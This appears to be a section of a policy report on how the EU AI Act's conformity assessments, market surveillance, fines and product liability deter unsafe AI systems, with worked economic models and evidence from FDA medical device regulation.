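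Liability could make assessors pay for their mistakes. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance, unless the member state takes on the liability or carries out the assessment itself. Notified bodies that breach certain duties under the Act also face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But the insurance requirement does not give an injured person a right to compensation from the assessor.

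The PIP litigation shows how uncertain such claims can be. In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court of Justice held that the old medical device rules did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but did require them to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left the conditions for liability to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women in 2021.

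Stricter liability would give assessors a strong reason to be careful, but it could also make them refuse unusual systems or leave the market, and there are already too few assessors. Insurance weakens both effects because the insurer pays for most mistakes, although it may charge careless assessors more. People harmed by biased software would also find it harder to sue than women with PIP implants did. The women could have their implants removed and examined, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that the employer used an AI system.

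## What happens when an assessment is skipped or wrong

Suppose in spring 2028 the hiring firm's tool is on sale with a CE marking and still scores people lower for career breaks. The firm may have missed the fault or hidden it, or it may have signed the declaration without doing an assessment. Customers cannot tell which, because they never see the technical documentation. The firm faces little risk of consequences unless somebody notices the fault.

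### How a faulty system comes to notice

The provider should be the first to notice a problem. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, it must carry out post-market monitoring, which means actively collecting performance data for as long as the AI system is in use and checking whether the system still meets the requirements. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider has to write it before release. The Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start to apply to hiring tools. The template will be voluntary because the 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to impose one.

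The hiring firm has difficulty getting the most useful data because its customers hold it. Only these employers know whom they interviewed and hired, and an employer that suspects its figures look bad has a reason not to share them.

Providers must also report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. They must do so as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident or probably did, and the European Commission's *Article 73* sets these outer limits, counted from when the provider (or sometimes the deployer) becomes aware of it:

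- 15 days in ordinary cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure

The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

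A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so illegal discrimination by the hiring tool would have to be reported. But discrimination is harder to notice than a power failure, because it may show up only in statistics. The tool could reject hundreds of suitable people without any single event that a manager would call an incident. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident is serious. The Commission was due to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 and published a draft for consultation that September.

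The maker of the imaging module would report a missed tumour under the medical device rules. The AI Act's additional reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Employers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, so a rejected applicant should know that one was used. An applicant can't see how the system ranked the others, but the firm's engineers can, and EU law protects employees who report breaches of the Act.

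Authorities can also look for faults themselves, because general EU product law lets them inspect without warning and buy products under a false identity. An official could pose as a small employer, subscribe to the hiring tool and submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a two-year gap in one. This test would be cheap and would not depend on the firm's records, so it is probably the most promising way to catch this fault.

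### From suspicion to withdrawal

An authority that takes an interest in a system can see much more than a customer can. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives it full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary for its work. It can get the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has found other tests and checks insufficient.

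The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out what follows.

1. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates the system against all the Act's requirements. Where fundamental rights are at risk, it must involve the public bodies that protect them.
2. If the system fails, the authority orders the provider to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The provider has 15 working days at most.
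3. The provider must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, including those in other countries.
4. If the provider does not do enough, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system in its own country, or has it withdrawn or recalled.
5. Other authorities and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must also restrict the system.

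The hiring firm could hardly retrain and retest its tool in 15 working days, so it would probably have to switch off the ranking until that work was done. A small company with one product may fear that more than a fine.

For products such as the imaging module, authorities instead use the procedures in the product's own law if these give equivalent protection. A provider that classified its system as not high-risk through an honest mistake may avoid a fine under the European Commission's *Article 80* if it corrects the mistake in time. A missing CE marking or declaration is a breach even if the system works well.

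Authorities can intervene against a dangerous system even if its assessment was valid. Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, an authority that finds a system compliant but still risky must require the provider to remove the risk. This power matters because a provider can pass an assessment by choosing a lenient threshold.

### The fines

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* contains the amended Article 99, which sets three ceilings. For a large company, the higher of the fixed amount and the percentage of worldwide annual turnover applies. For small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, the lower one does. The last two columns apply these rules to a small firm with a turnover of €10 million and a large company with €2 billion.

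| Breach | Ceiling | Small firm | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €700,000 | €140 million |
| Duties of providers, deployers, importers, notified bodies and others | €15 million or 3% | €300,000 | €60 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority or notified body | €7.5 million or 1% | €100,000 | €20 million |

Skipping a conformity assessment falls in the second row. The 2026 amendments extended the lower ceilings to "small mid-caps", companies too big to count as small or medium-sized enterprises but not yet large. This extension does not cover prohibited practices.

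Authorities must consider, among other things, how many people the breach harmed, whether it was deliberate, what the company gained from it, and whether the company reported it. The last factor gives a company that discovers a fault some reason to report it.

The maximum fines for small firms are low. If the biased tool earned the hiring firm €500,000 a year in profit, a €300,000 fine would equal about seven months of that profit. The legislators reasonably wanted to avoid bankrupting small companies, but a small company's hiring tool can reject as many people as a large one's. For such a firm, the order to withdraw the tool has to be the main deterrent.

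### The AI Office's stronger powers

Articles 75a to 75c give the AI Office detailed powers over the systems it supervises, such as a hiring tool that a large AI company built on its own model.

Officials from the office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, though some inspections need a judge's permission. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The office can order a company to give access to a system and explain it, or to keep any data needed for the case. If a company has not complied, the office can also reclaim the full cost of its supervision and enforcement, including staff costs, so a company that prolongs an investigation may owe more.

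The office can close a case by making the company's commitments binding, such as a promise to retest the tool every quarter and publish the results by group. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its promise, if the facts change materially, or if the company supplied incomplete or misleading information. Commitments can get a fault fixed faster than a long dispute would. They may also weaken deterrence, because a company that expects to settle without a fine risks little by waiting until it is caught.

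If there is no settlement, the office sends the company its preliminary findings before adopting a decision. It can then order changes and impose fines up to the ceilings in Article 99. For these companies, the second tier of fines covers every applicable provision of the Act, including those Article 99 does not list.

A company that refuses to cooperate or to obey an order can face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The wording is clumsy, but on the natural reading, a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, could owe up to €500,000 for each day of delay. The office must publish its decisions on commitments and non-compliance, including the names of the companies and any penalties, so customers can learn about them.

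### What a signature adds

The declaration of conformity makes it harder for a company to deny responsibility later. Under the European Commission's *Article 47*, a provider that draws up the declaration assumes responsibility for the system's compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex V*, the declaration must identify the system and the provider, state that the system complies with the Act, list any harmonised standards used, and carry the signatory's name, function and signature. It must also state that the provider alone is responsible for issuing it.

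The Act's fines apply to the company, so the head of product who signs the declaration for the hiring firm does not become personally liable under the Act just for signing. But the declaration carries that person's name, and the firm must keep it for ten years along with the technical documentation. A careful manager will probably ask to see the test results before signing, and this may be the declaration's most useful effect.

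A false declaration can also make the penalty worse. The lowest tier of fines covers only false information given in reply to a request, so it does not apply when the firm first signs the declaration, but it could apply when an authority asks for the declaration and the firm hands it over. By then the firm has also breached its duties as a provider, which carries a higher maximum fine, and a file that mentions the bias is good evidence that it acted deliberately. Depending on national law, customers who relied on the declaration may have claims against the firm, or it may be prosecuted for fraud.

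A firm that never looks for bias breaks the Act, which requires it to look. But it can plead carelessness more easily than a firm that tests for bias and ignores the result, which leaves evidence against itself.

### Who can claim compensation

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

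Under the directive, if the claimant shows that a product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective. The manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. Suppose the maker of the imaging module never tested it on an older type of scanner that many hospitals use, and the module misses a patient's tumour on a scan from one of these machines. If the patient can show that the lack of testing breached the AI Act's requirements on data or accuracy, they don't have to explain to a court what was wrong inside the model. They still have to show that the defect caused the harm, though the court can presume this too if the harm is typical of such a defect.

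Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presume that the product was defective if it refuses. A patient's lawyer, as well as an authority, could therefore see the technical documentation. The directive sets no upper limit on compensation, so for a small company a serious injury could cost far more than the highest fine.

A company can be liable for a defective product even if the product complies with the AI Act and has passed its assessment, although courts take safety requirements into account. A patient harmed by a module sold in 2027, before the AI Act's requirements apply to medical devices, could rely on the new directive and on a breach of the medical device rules, but probably not on a breach of the AI Act.

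The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or lost salary as such, so it will not help a rejected job applicant.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped more because it dealt with fault-based claims and could have covered discrimination. Courts could have ordered providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that a breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant can still use discrimination law, which eases the burden of proof once the facts suggest discrimination, but the obvious defendant is the employer. The firm that built the tool may pay only if the employer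 seeks to recover the money from it.

### How often CE-marked products fail checks

AI systems have no record yet, but other products with the CE marking do. When the Commission proposed stricter market surveillance in December 2017, it reported the share of inspected products that failed EU requirements on safety or consumer information:

- Toys: 32%
- Electronics: 58%
- Construction products: 47%
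- Personal protective equipment: 40%

These figures do not mean that a third of all toys are unsafe, because inspectors usually pick products they already suspect. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of toy on sale and inspectors choose the 1,000 that look worst. If 32% of those fail, and 2% of the other 9,000 would fail, the failure rate across all 10,000 is 5%. The figures also combine dangerous products with those that merely lack the right information. The Commission was arguing for stricter rules when it published them.

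For the same reasons, the 40% for protective equipment, much of which a notified body must assess, doesn't show that outside assessment achieves little. The figures do show that many products reach the market with a marking they should not have, and that inspectors can find them. Bad AI systems may be harder to find. An experienced inspector can often spot a badly made toy by looking at it, but would have to test a hiring tool to find out whether it is biased.

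### Enforcement so far

No authority can yet punish a provider for skipping an AI conformity assessment, because the duty has not begun. Under other parts of the Act, the Commission gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time.

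The office sent these providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called incidents at AI labs the first test of enforcement. By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission is evidently willing to use its powers early, but sending questions is much easier than proving a breach and defending a fine in court.

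National authorities will oversee most hiring tools, and they are less ready. In June 2026, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither a market surveillance authority nor a notifying authority, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute counted nine countries as fully prepared, which somewhat understates readiness to police the market because a country needs both authorities to qualify. Spain does not qualify, although its AI agency, AESIA, has existed since 2023 and already has the market surveillance role. Germany's unfinished bill would give both roles to the Federal Network Agency.

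The countries that have decided have chosen very different arrangements. Cyprus gave everything to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. A single office can build expertise in AI more easily. Specialised bodies know their industries better, but some may handle too few AI cases to learn how to test a model.

All 27 countries have designated the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality and data protection authorities. But under the amended Article 77, these bodies must request a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority. In a country without one, an equality body cannot use the AI Act to get the documentation for a discriminatory hiring tool.

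## When a check before release changes what developers build

Whether a developer adds safeguards depends partly on what it expects to lose without them. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how a check before release can change the decision.

Suppose the firm that sells the tool for ranking job applicants knows that its scoring is biased and could fix it. Five quantities matter:

- V is what the tool will earn over its lifetime, here €10 million.
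- s is the cost of adequate safeguards, here €2 million.
- q is the chance that the assessment blocks the tool if it lacks them.
- p is the chance that someone catches an unsafe tool after release, here 5%.
- F is what the firm then loses in fines, compensation and sales, here €15 million.

A safe tool brings in V − s, or €8 million. An unsafe tool earns nothing if the assessment blocks it. If it gets through, it earns V minus an expected penalty of pF, so its expected profit is (1 − q)(V − pF). Safeguards therefore pay when

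s < qV + (1 − q)pF

Without an assessment, q is zero and the right-hand side is 5% of €15 million, or €0.75 million. Fixing the bias would cost €2 million, so the firm leaves it in place. If the assessment blocks 30% of unsafe tools, the right-hand side rises to €3.525 million and the firm fixes the scoring. It would do so for any q above about 13.5%.

The check has such a large effect because it puts all the tool's earnings at risk, and because it is six times as likely to stop the tool as anyone is to catch it later. It has less effect on products that earn less, because less is at risk. If the tool would earn only €4 million, the right-hand side would be €1.725 million and the firm would choose the unsafe version. The figure for F is also on the high side, since the maximum fine for a small firm is far below €15 million and most of its loss would come from lost sales.

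### Screening and incentives

An assessment can block unsafe systems just before release, which is a screening effect. It can also lead developers to add safeguards before they apply, which is an incentive effect. Counting rejections measures only the screening effect.

Suppose 1,000 firms like the hiring firm face safeguard costs spread evenly between zero and €5 million. Without an assessment, the 150 firms with costs below €0.75 million add safeguards and the other 850 sell unsafe tools. With an assessment and q at 30%, 705 firms add safeguards. The other 295 submit unsafe tools, of which the assessors reject about 88 and about 207 reach the market. The assessment therefore reduces the number of unsafe tools on sale by about 643, of which 555 come from more firms adding safeguards and only 88 from rejections.

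Now suppose the firms wrongly expect the assessors to approve everything. The same 850 firms submit unsafe tools, the assessors reject 255, and 595 reach the market. The assessors reject nearly three times as many tools as before, yet the regime works much worse. A notified body that refuses few certificates may be lenient, or its strictness may have persuaded providers to do good work, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of refusals.

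### What can weaken or reverse the effect

The basic calculation leaves out several things that matter in practice. The table starts from the same numbers and adds them.

| Circumstances | Safeguards pay if they cost less than | Does the firm add them? |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | €0.75 million | No |
| Assessment permanently blocks 30% of unsafe tools | €3.525 million | Yes |
| It also rejects 10% of safe tools | €2.525 million | Yes |
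| It also rejects 30% of safe tools | €0.525 million | No |
| A refused firm can fix the tool and reapply, losing €1 million | €1.18 million | No |
| The firm can avoid the assessment by giving up €1 million in sales | €1.25 million | No |

If assessors reject safe tools with probability r, safeguards are profitable when s is less than (q − r)V + (1 − q)pF. The incentive to add them depends mainly on the gap between q and r. An assessor who rejects safe and unsafe tools equally often makes safeguards less attractive than no assessment would, because the firm may pay for them and still be unable to sell.

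Under the AI Act, a provider can correct its system after a refusal and apply again. It then loses only the cost of the delay, d, so it may submit the unsafe tool first and pay for safeguards only if it has to. Adding them from the start is cheaper when their cost, s, is less than pF + qd/(1 − q). If the tool earns €2 million a year, a refusal would have to delay it by almost a year and a half to make it worthwhile for the hiring firm to add the safeguards first. Slow reassessment therefore strengthens deterrence, though a provider that made an honest mistake suffers the same delay.

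Whether a firm drops a project or submits an unsafe tool can depend on when it considers the assessment. Suppose developing the tool costs €8 million and the assessment €0.5 million. Safeguards cost €2 million if the firm plans them from the start, but €4 million if it has to collect new training data at the end. A firm that calculates this at the start drops the project, because it would lose €0.5 million on a safe tool and about €2 million on an unsafe one. A firm that first considers the assessment when the tool is finished has already spent the €8 million. It can now expect €5.5 million from a safe tool and almost €6 million from an unsafe one, so it submits the unsafe one.

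**The cost of the assessment** doesn't affect the choice between a safe and an unsafe tool, because the firm pays it for both, but it can end a project altogether. For example, a tool for recruiting sign-language interpreters might earn €1 million before the firm pays €0.6 million for safeguards. Without an assessment, a safe version would make €0.4 million and an unsafe one €0.25 million, so the firm would build the safe one. A €0.5 million assessment would make both unprofitable, so the regime would deter a safe tool and no unsafe one. In general, the regime deters a safe project when the cost of safeguards and assessment, plus the expected loss from wrongful rejection, exceeds what the project would otherwise earn.

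The hiring firm might avoid the assessment by relabelling its tool. It would lose €1 million in sales because it could no longer advertise the ranking, and it would run the same 5% risk of being caught. The expected cost is €1.75 million, compared with €2.5 million for safeguards and an assessment. A better chance of catching relabelled tools would discourage this, and so would a cheaper assessment. Stricter assessors would not, because they never see the tool.

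### Self-assessment by a dishonest provider

Under internal control, a provider that wants to sell a tool it knows to be faulty can pass it. For such a provider q is zero, and the assessment can deter it only by raising p or F. In the hiring firm's case, p would have to rise from 5% to more than 13%, or F from €15 million to more than €40 million. Smaller increases in both would also work, such as raising p to 11% and F to €20 million.

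The technical documentation and the signed declaration may raise both a little. But the documentation does not raise p if no authority asks for it, and a dishonest firm can leave the bias out of it.

A careless provider does not make this calculation, because it does not know that its tool is biased. If the required tests reveal the bias and the provider fixes it, the benefit comes from better information rather than fear of being caught. Internal control could therefore make many systems safer while barely deterring the providers that cause the most concern.

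### Why penalties after harm may not be enough

If p and F were high enough, a check before release would be unnecessary. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, studied when this is realistic and identified four factors that determine whether liability or safety rules control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company responsible could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

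Rules have an advantage over liability when companies can't pay for all the harm they cause or when victims don't sue. A company worth €5 million that could cause €50 million of harm has no financial reason to worry about the other €45 million. If only one victim in ten sues, a company pays for only a fraction of the harm it causes, which also weakens its incentive to take care. Differences in knowledge can favour either approach. A company usually knows its own product best, and liability lets it use that knowledge to choose its precautions. But an authority that deals with many companies may know of a danger that none of them has noticed.

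*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares mathematically how much firms spend on care under liability and under regulation. Spending more on care makes an accident less likely. Ideally, each firm would minimise the sum of that spending and the expected harm. Under liability, a firm counts only the harm it expects to pay for, so it spends too little. Under regulation, the authority cannot tell which firms are riskier, so it sets one standard that suits the average firm. Low-risk firms then spend too much on care, and high-risk firms spend too little.

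An invented example with this structure shows why a combination can work better than either method alone. Two hiring firms can each reduce the chance of harm to 1/(1 + x) by spending x million euros on care. The firm that sells to small shops could cause €4 million of harm, and the one that sells to multinationals could cause €16 million. Both could pay for all the harm they cause, but victims sue only half the time.

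| | Low-risk firm's care | High-risk firm's care | Average cost of care and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | €1.00 million | €3.00 million | €5.00 million |
| Liability alone | €0.41 million | €1.83 million | €5.36 million |
| One standard for both, no liability | €2.16 million | €2.16 million | €5.32 million |
| Liability with a standard of €1 million | €1.00 million | €1.83 million | €5.24 million |

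The best standard is less than half as strict when liability also applies as when the standard is used alone. Liability already leads the high-risk firm to do more than the standard requires, so the authority can set the standard to suit the low-risk firm. Shavell showed that combining the two generally works best, unless liability is so weak that it adds nothing to the standard or so perfect that the standard is unnecessary.

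For hiring tools, the argument for rules is strong, because rejected applicants rarely learn enough to sue. Patients with a missed tumour have medical records and a serious injury, so liability can put more pressure on the maker of the imaging module. However, Shavell assumed that firms must meet the standard before they can operate. Under internal control, a firm can operate on its own declaration that it has met the requirements. The AI Act also lets providers choose many of their own metrics and thresholds. This freedom addresses Shavell's worry about uniform standards, because an honest provider can fit the safeguards to its product, but it also lets a dishonest provider do very little.

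The problem of limited assets is worst in a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines a race to build artificial general intelligence and points out that no legal system would survive an existential catastrophe to collect damages. Developers could instead post collateral before release, but full deterrence would require twice the economic loss from a global catastrophe, which is probably more than any developer could provide.

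According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), even sophisticated compliance procedures cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system. A hiring tool could pass every test before release and then discriminate because of how an employer combines it with other software. This is a good reason to keep liability alongside the assessment, which is still worth doing because it can catch other faults before release.

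#### Uncertainty about what courts will expect

Shavell's case for combining the two methods depends on some companies being unable to pay or not being sued. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987; journal version 1990), found a reason to combine them that applies even if every victim sues and every company can pay.

In Kolstad and colleagues' model, a company pays for harm only if a court decides that it took too little care, and it cannot know beforehand how much care the court will expect. If it has a fairly precise idea, a little extra care makes it almost certain to escape liability, so it tends to take more care than is ideal. If it has only a vague idea, the same extra care gives it little protection, so it tends to take too little. The researchers gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that companies could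 hardly guess what courts would demand, and AI is in a similar position now.

A legal minimum can correct this. Suppose the hiring firm thinks a court might expect it to have tested for bias against one, two, three or four groups of applicants, all equally likely. If it tests for two, it has a 50% chance of losing in court, and testing for a third group would lower this by 25 percentage points. If a new law then requires tests for at least two groups, the firm knows that no court will accept one. Its chance of losing with two rises to 67%, and testing for a third group would now lower this by 33 points, so the firm is more willing to go beyond the legal minimum.

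Kolstad and colleagues concluded that the minimum should usually be lower than the ideal level of care, since uncertainty about the courts will lead companies to take more care than the minimum requires. They also warned that a minimum makes things worse if companies are already too cautious. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, showed that the case for combining the methods needs one mild extra assumption.

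This argument is strongest when the rules are specific. A requirement for "appropriate" accuracy gives a company little idea of the minimum a court would accept, whereas a harmonised standard that listed the groups to test would be much clearer. The argument also applies mainly to national laws under which a claimant has to prove carelessness, because the EU's rules on defective products do not require such proof.

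### A fee that drives unsafe developers away

In the basic calculation, a firm that cannot afford to fix its unsafe tool still submits it, because submitting costs nothing and 70% of unsafe tools pass the check. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) studied how a regulator could deter such firms from submitting, even though it cannot see inside their systems.

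In the model, a regulator charges an entry fee and then grants a licence that caps the provider's earnings based on test results. For example, the fee might be €1 million and the cap €10 million after a pass and zero after a failure. A safe tool that passes 90% of the time can expect to earn €9 million. An unsafe tool that passes 8% of the time can expect only €0.8 million, which is less than the fee, so a rational provider would not enter. The scheme deters unsafe tools as long as their chance of passing is no higher than the fee divided by the maximum earnings, which is 10% here.

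The fee needed to deter unsafe tools depends heavily on how accurate the test is. In the hiring firm's case, an unsafe tool with a 30% chance of rejection would still earn about €6.5 million on average, so only a very large fee would deter the firm. If assessors rejected 95% of unsafe tools, the average would fall below €0.5 million, and the ordinary cost of an assessment might be enough.

Singh and colleagues asked when a regulator can keep every unsafe provider out while giving every safe one a reason to enter. They proved that this is possible only if a random mixture of unsafe systems always counts as unsafe. More precisely, the possible test results of unsafe systems must form a closed, convex set, called a credal set. If the rules lack this property, providers can exploit them or the regulator has to exclude some safe systems.

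Suppose a hiring tool must find at least 80% of the suitable applicants with career breaks and 80% of those without. One version finds 95% of the first group and 70% of the second, and another does the opposite. Both fail, but a provider can pass without improving either one by sending each applicant to a version at random, which finds 82.5% of each group. This is arguably not cheating, since the two groups get equal treatment on average, but it would not satisfy a regulator that wanted a single version to meet both thresholds.

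Any checklist can have this weakness if failing one item means failing overall. Singh and colleagues suggest that a regulator could also prohibit all the mixtures, which would exclude some safe providers, or replace the test of the worst-treated group with a weighted average. However, good results for one group can hide bad results for another in a weighted average.

In a simulation, a provider that mixed three forbidden patterns got a profitable licence from a regulator that checked its results against each pattern separately, but not from one that checked against every mixture. The researchers also tested two image classifiers on photographs of birds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared in front of water, so a model could do well by using the background instead of the bird. The regulator charged a fee of 15 units for a licence and capped its earnings at 250. The licence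 for a model trained to cope with unusual backgrounds reached the cap, while the licence for an ordinary model never earned back the fee.

The AI Act has many requirements but no licence whose value rises with test results. The notified body procedure comes closest, since the provider pays for an assessment and cannot sell a system that fails. Under internal control, the provider runs the tests itself, so the scheme proposed by Singh and colleagues would not work. They also assume that providers know whether their systems comply. A small firm that has never tested for bias may pay the fee because it sincerely believes its system complies.

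### When one company builds on another's model

Many AI products combine one company's general-purpose model with another company's application. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) showed that a weak safety rule that applies only to the application's builder can make the product less safe.

In their model, the regulator first announces a minimum level of safety. The two companies agree how to share the revenue, which increases with the safety of the final product. The model developer then decides how much safety to build in, and the application builder adds to it. Each company's costs rise with the square of its contribution, so doubling the contribution quadruples the cost.

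In the simplest version, the final product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the companies share revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and makes a profit of 0.1875. Suppose the regulator requires the application builder to deliver at least 0.49, slightly less than the two already achieve. The model developer can stop investing, because the application builder must reach 0.49 even without its help. Safety falls to 0.49. The model developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the application builder's drops to about 0.005.

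That is a tiny fall in safety, but a weaker rule can reduce safety more. If the companies split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and one just above 0.375 makes it about a quarter less safe. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in this version of the model, there is always some weak rule that reduces safety, however the companies share the revenue, unless one of them takes it all.

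Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the model developer must reach 0.5 and the application builder must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company makes 0.25, a third more than without regulation. Without the law, both companies would gain from an agreement to invest more, but each would be tempted to break it. With the law, each can count on the other to invest. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 cases in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. The rules that backfired were weak and fell mainly on the application builder, while those that benefited both companies fell about equally on the two.

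If the hiring firm builds its tool on another company's language model, the AI Act makes the hiring firm responsible for the assessment. The model company does not have to help if it has clearly excluded high-risk uses. This resembles the arrangement that backfires. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models solve this problem only if they cover the same risks. Protecting a model from hackers, for example, does not address bias against people with career breaks.

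*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more encouraging conclusion. It considers a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The firms bear the cost when the chatbot gives bad advice, and both they and the supplier can reduce mistakes by collecting more data for safety training. Each firm decides how much safety is worth paying for and adds whatever the supplier has not provided. A firm that wants 100 units adds 60 if the supplier provides 40, and none if the supplier provides 120.

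Tsoy found that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit its work brings to the firms. A legal minimum below the level the firms already want has no effect, and a higher one makes the product safer without reducing the supplier's investment. Very strict rules can cut profits so far that the firms stop using the model or the supplier leaves the market. Higher fines for accidents also increase investment. Subsidies do so without reducing profits, but the public pays for them.

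Laufer and colleagues find that a weak rule can backfire. Tsoy reaches a different result and attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events may also matter. Laufer and colleagues have the companies agree on their shares before anyone invests, so the model developer keeps its share even if it does nothing. In Tsoy's version, they negotiate after the supplier has invested, and a safer model can fetch a higher price. Real contracts could follow either order, so it is hard to predict whether a weak rule would backfire for a particular product.

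Tsoy also assumes that unsafe systems cost the firms money. This is reasonable for a travel agency, whose customers may complain or leave. But the hiring firm's customers are employers, not the applicants its tool wrongly rejects, so the firm may see little reason to invest in fairness unless the law requires it and the requirement is enforced. Tsoy's analysis does not cover catastrophic risks.

### The assumption that companies obey

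Laufer and colleagues assume penalties strict enough to ensure compliance, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. These simplifications are useful for studying how companies respond to each other, but they leave out much of the problem that the AI Act faces.

In the backfiring example, the rule sets a minimum safety level of 0.49. If the application builder gets no help from the model developer, it makes a profit of about 0.005 by complying. If it ignores the rule, it contributes only 0.25 and makes 0.0625. It will therefore break the law unless it expects a penalty of at least 0.058. If it does break the law after the model developer has stopped investing because it trusted the application builder to comply, the final product will have a safety level of 0.25, half of what the companies achieved without regulation.

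Both models also assume that the regulator can measure safety and compare it with a fixed minimum. The AI Act rarely sets such a minimum, so a provider can often choose a test that its system passes, which lowers q in the first calculation.

The assumption of compliance is more realistic for the shop's emotion-recognition system if a notified body has to certify it, because the provider cannot legally sell the system without a certificate. But nobody knows what share of unsafe AI systems a notified body would reject. In the hiring firm's calculation, a 10% chance of an unsafe system being rejected would have been too low to change its decision, and 15% would have been enough, provided that a rejection was final.

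## What pre-market approval and inspection have done in other industries

Nobody records the dangerous products that companies decided not to build, so no study measures deterrence directly. The closest substitutes are studies of how companies responded when a regulator tightened or relaxed a check, or inspected only some companies. The most useful ones cover medical devices, workplaces and mobile apps, and several of their results are evidence against strict approval.

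### What a strict check discourages

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. To sell a Class III device, a company generally needs FDA approval based on clinical evidence, which costs about $75 million on average. For a Class II device, it usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which costs about $24 million and delays release by ten months. For a Class I device, it generally only has to register its facilities. The cost figures come from a 2010 survey of mostly young companies, which had some reason to stress the burden.

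The FDA sometimes moves a type of medical device to a lower regulatory class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared device types before and after such moves with similar types that stayed in their class. Twelve types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, moved from Class III to Class II on the FDA's own initiative. Before the move, companies submitted about one new device of each type a year. Afterwards, they submitted about three more a year than expected from the comparison types. Patent filings more than doubled, and the later patents received two to three times as many citations. Companies new to the FDA entered each of these markets about once every 14 years before the move and about once every two years after it.

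The companies with the least experience of FDA approval increased their submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. Strict approval had evidently deterred many firms, especially newcomers, and the citations suggest that much of what they would have developed was worthwhile. Losing those products is a drawback of strict approval, unless they would also have been more dangerous.

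*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by the economist Ariel Dora Stern, finds that the first company to enter a new category of medical device waited 34% longer for approval than those that followed, a difference of 7.2 months. Stern estimates that such a delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Approvals became faster after the FDA published objective guidelines, by about 40% according to an earlier version of the paper, Stern (2014), which covers approvals from 1977 to 2007.

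In that version, the share of financially constrained firms was also 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. This fits the idea that slow approval keeps small firms from going first, but they may avoid new markets for other reasons, such as the expense of persuading doctors to try something unfamiliar. Stern studied delay and entry, so the results do not show whether the longer reviews prevented injuries.

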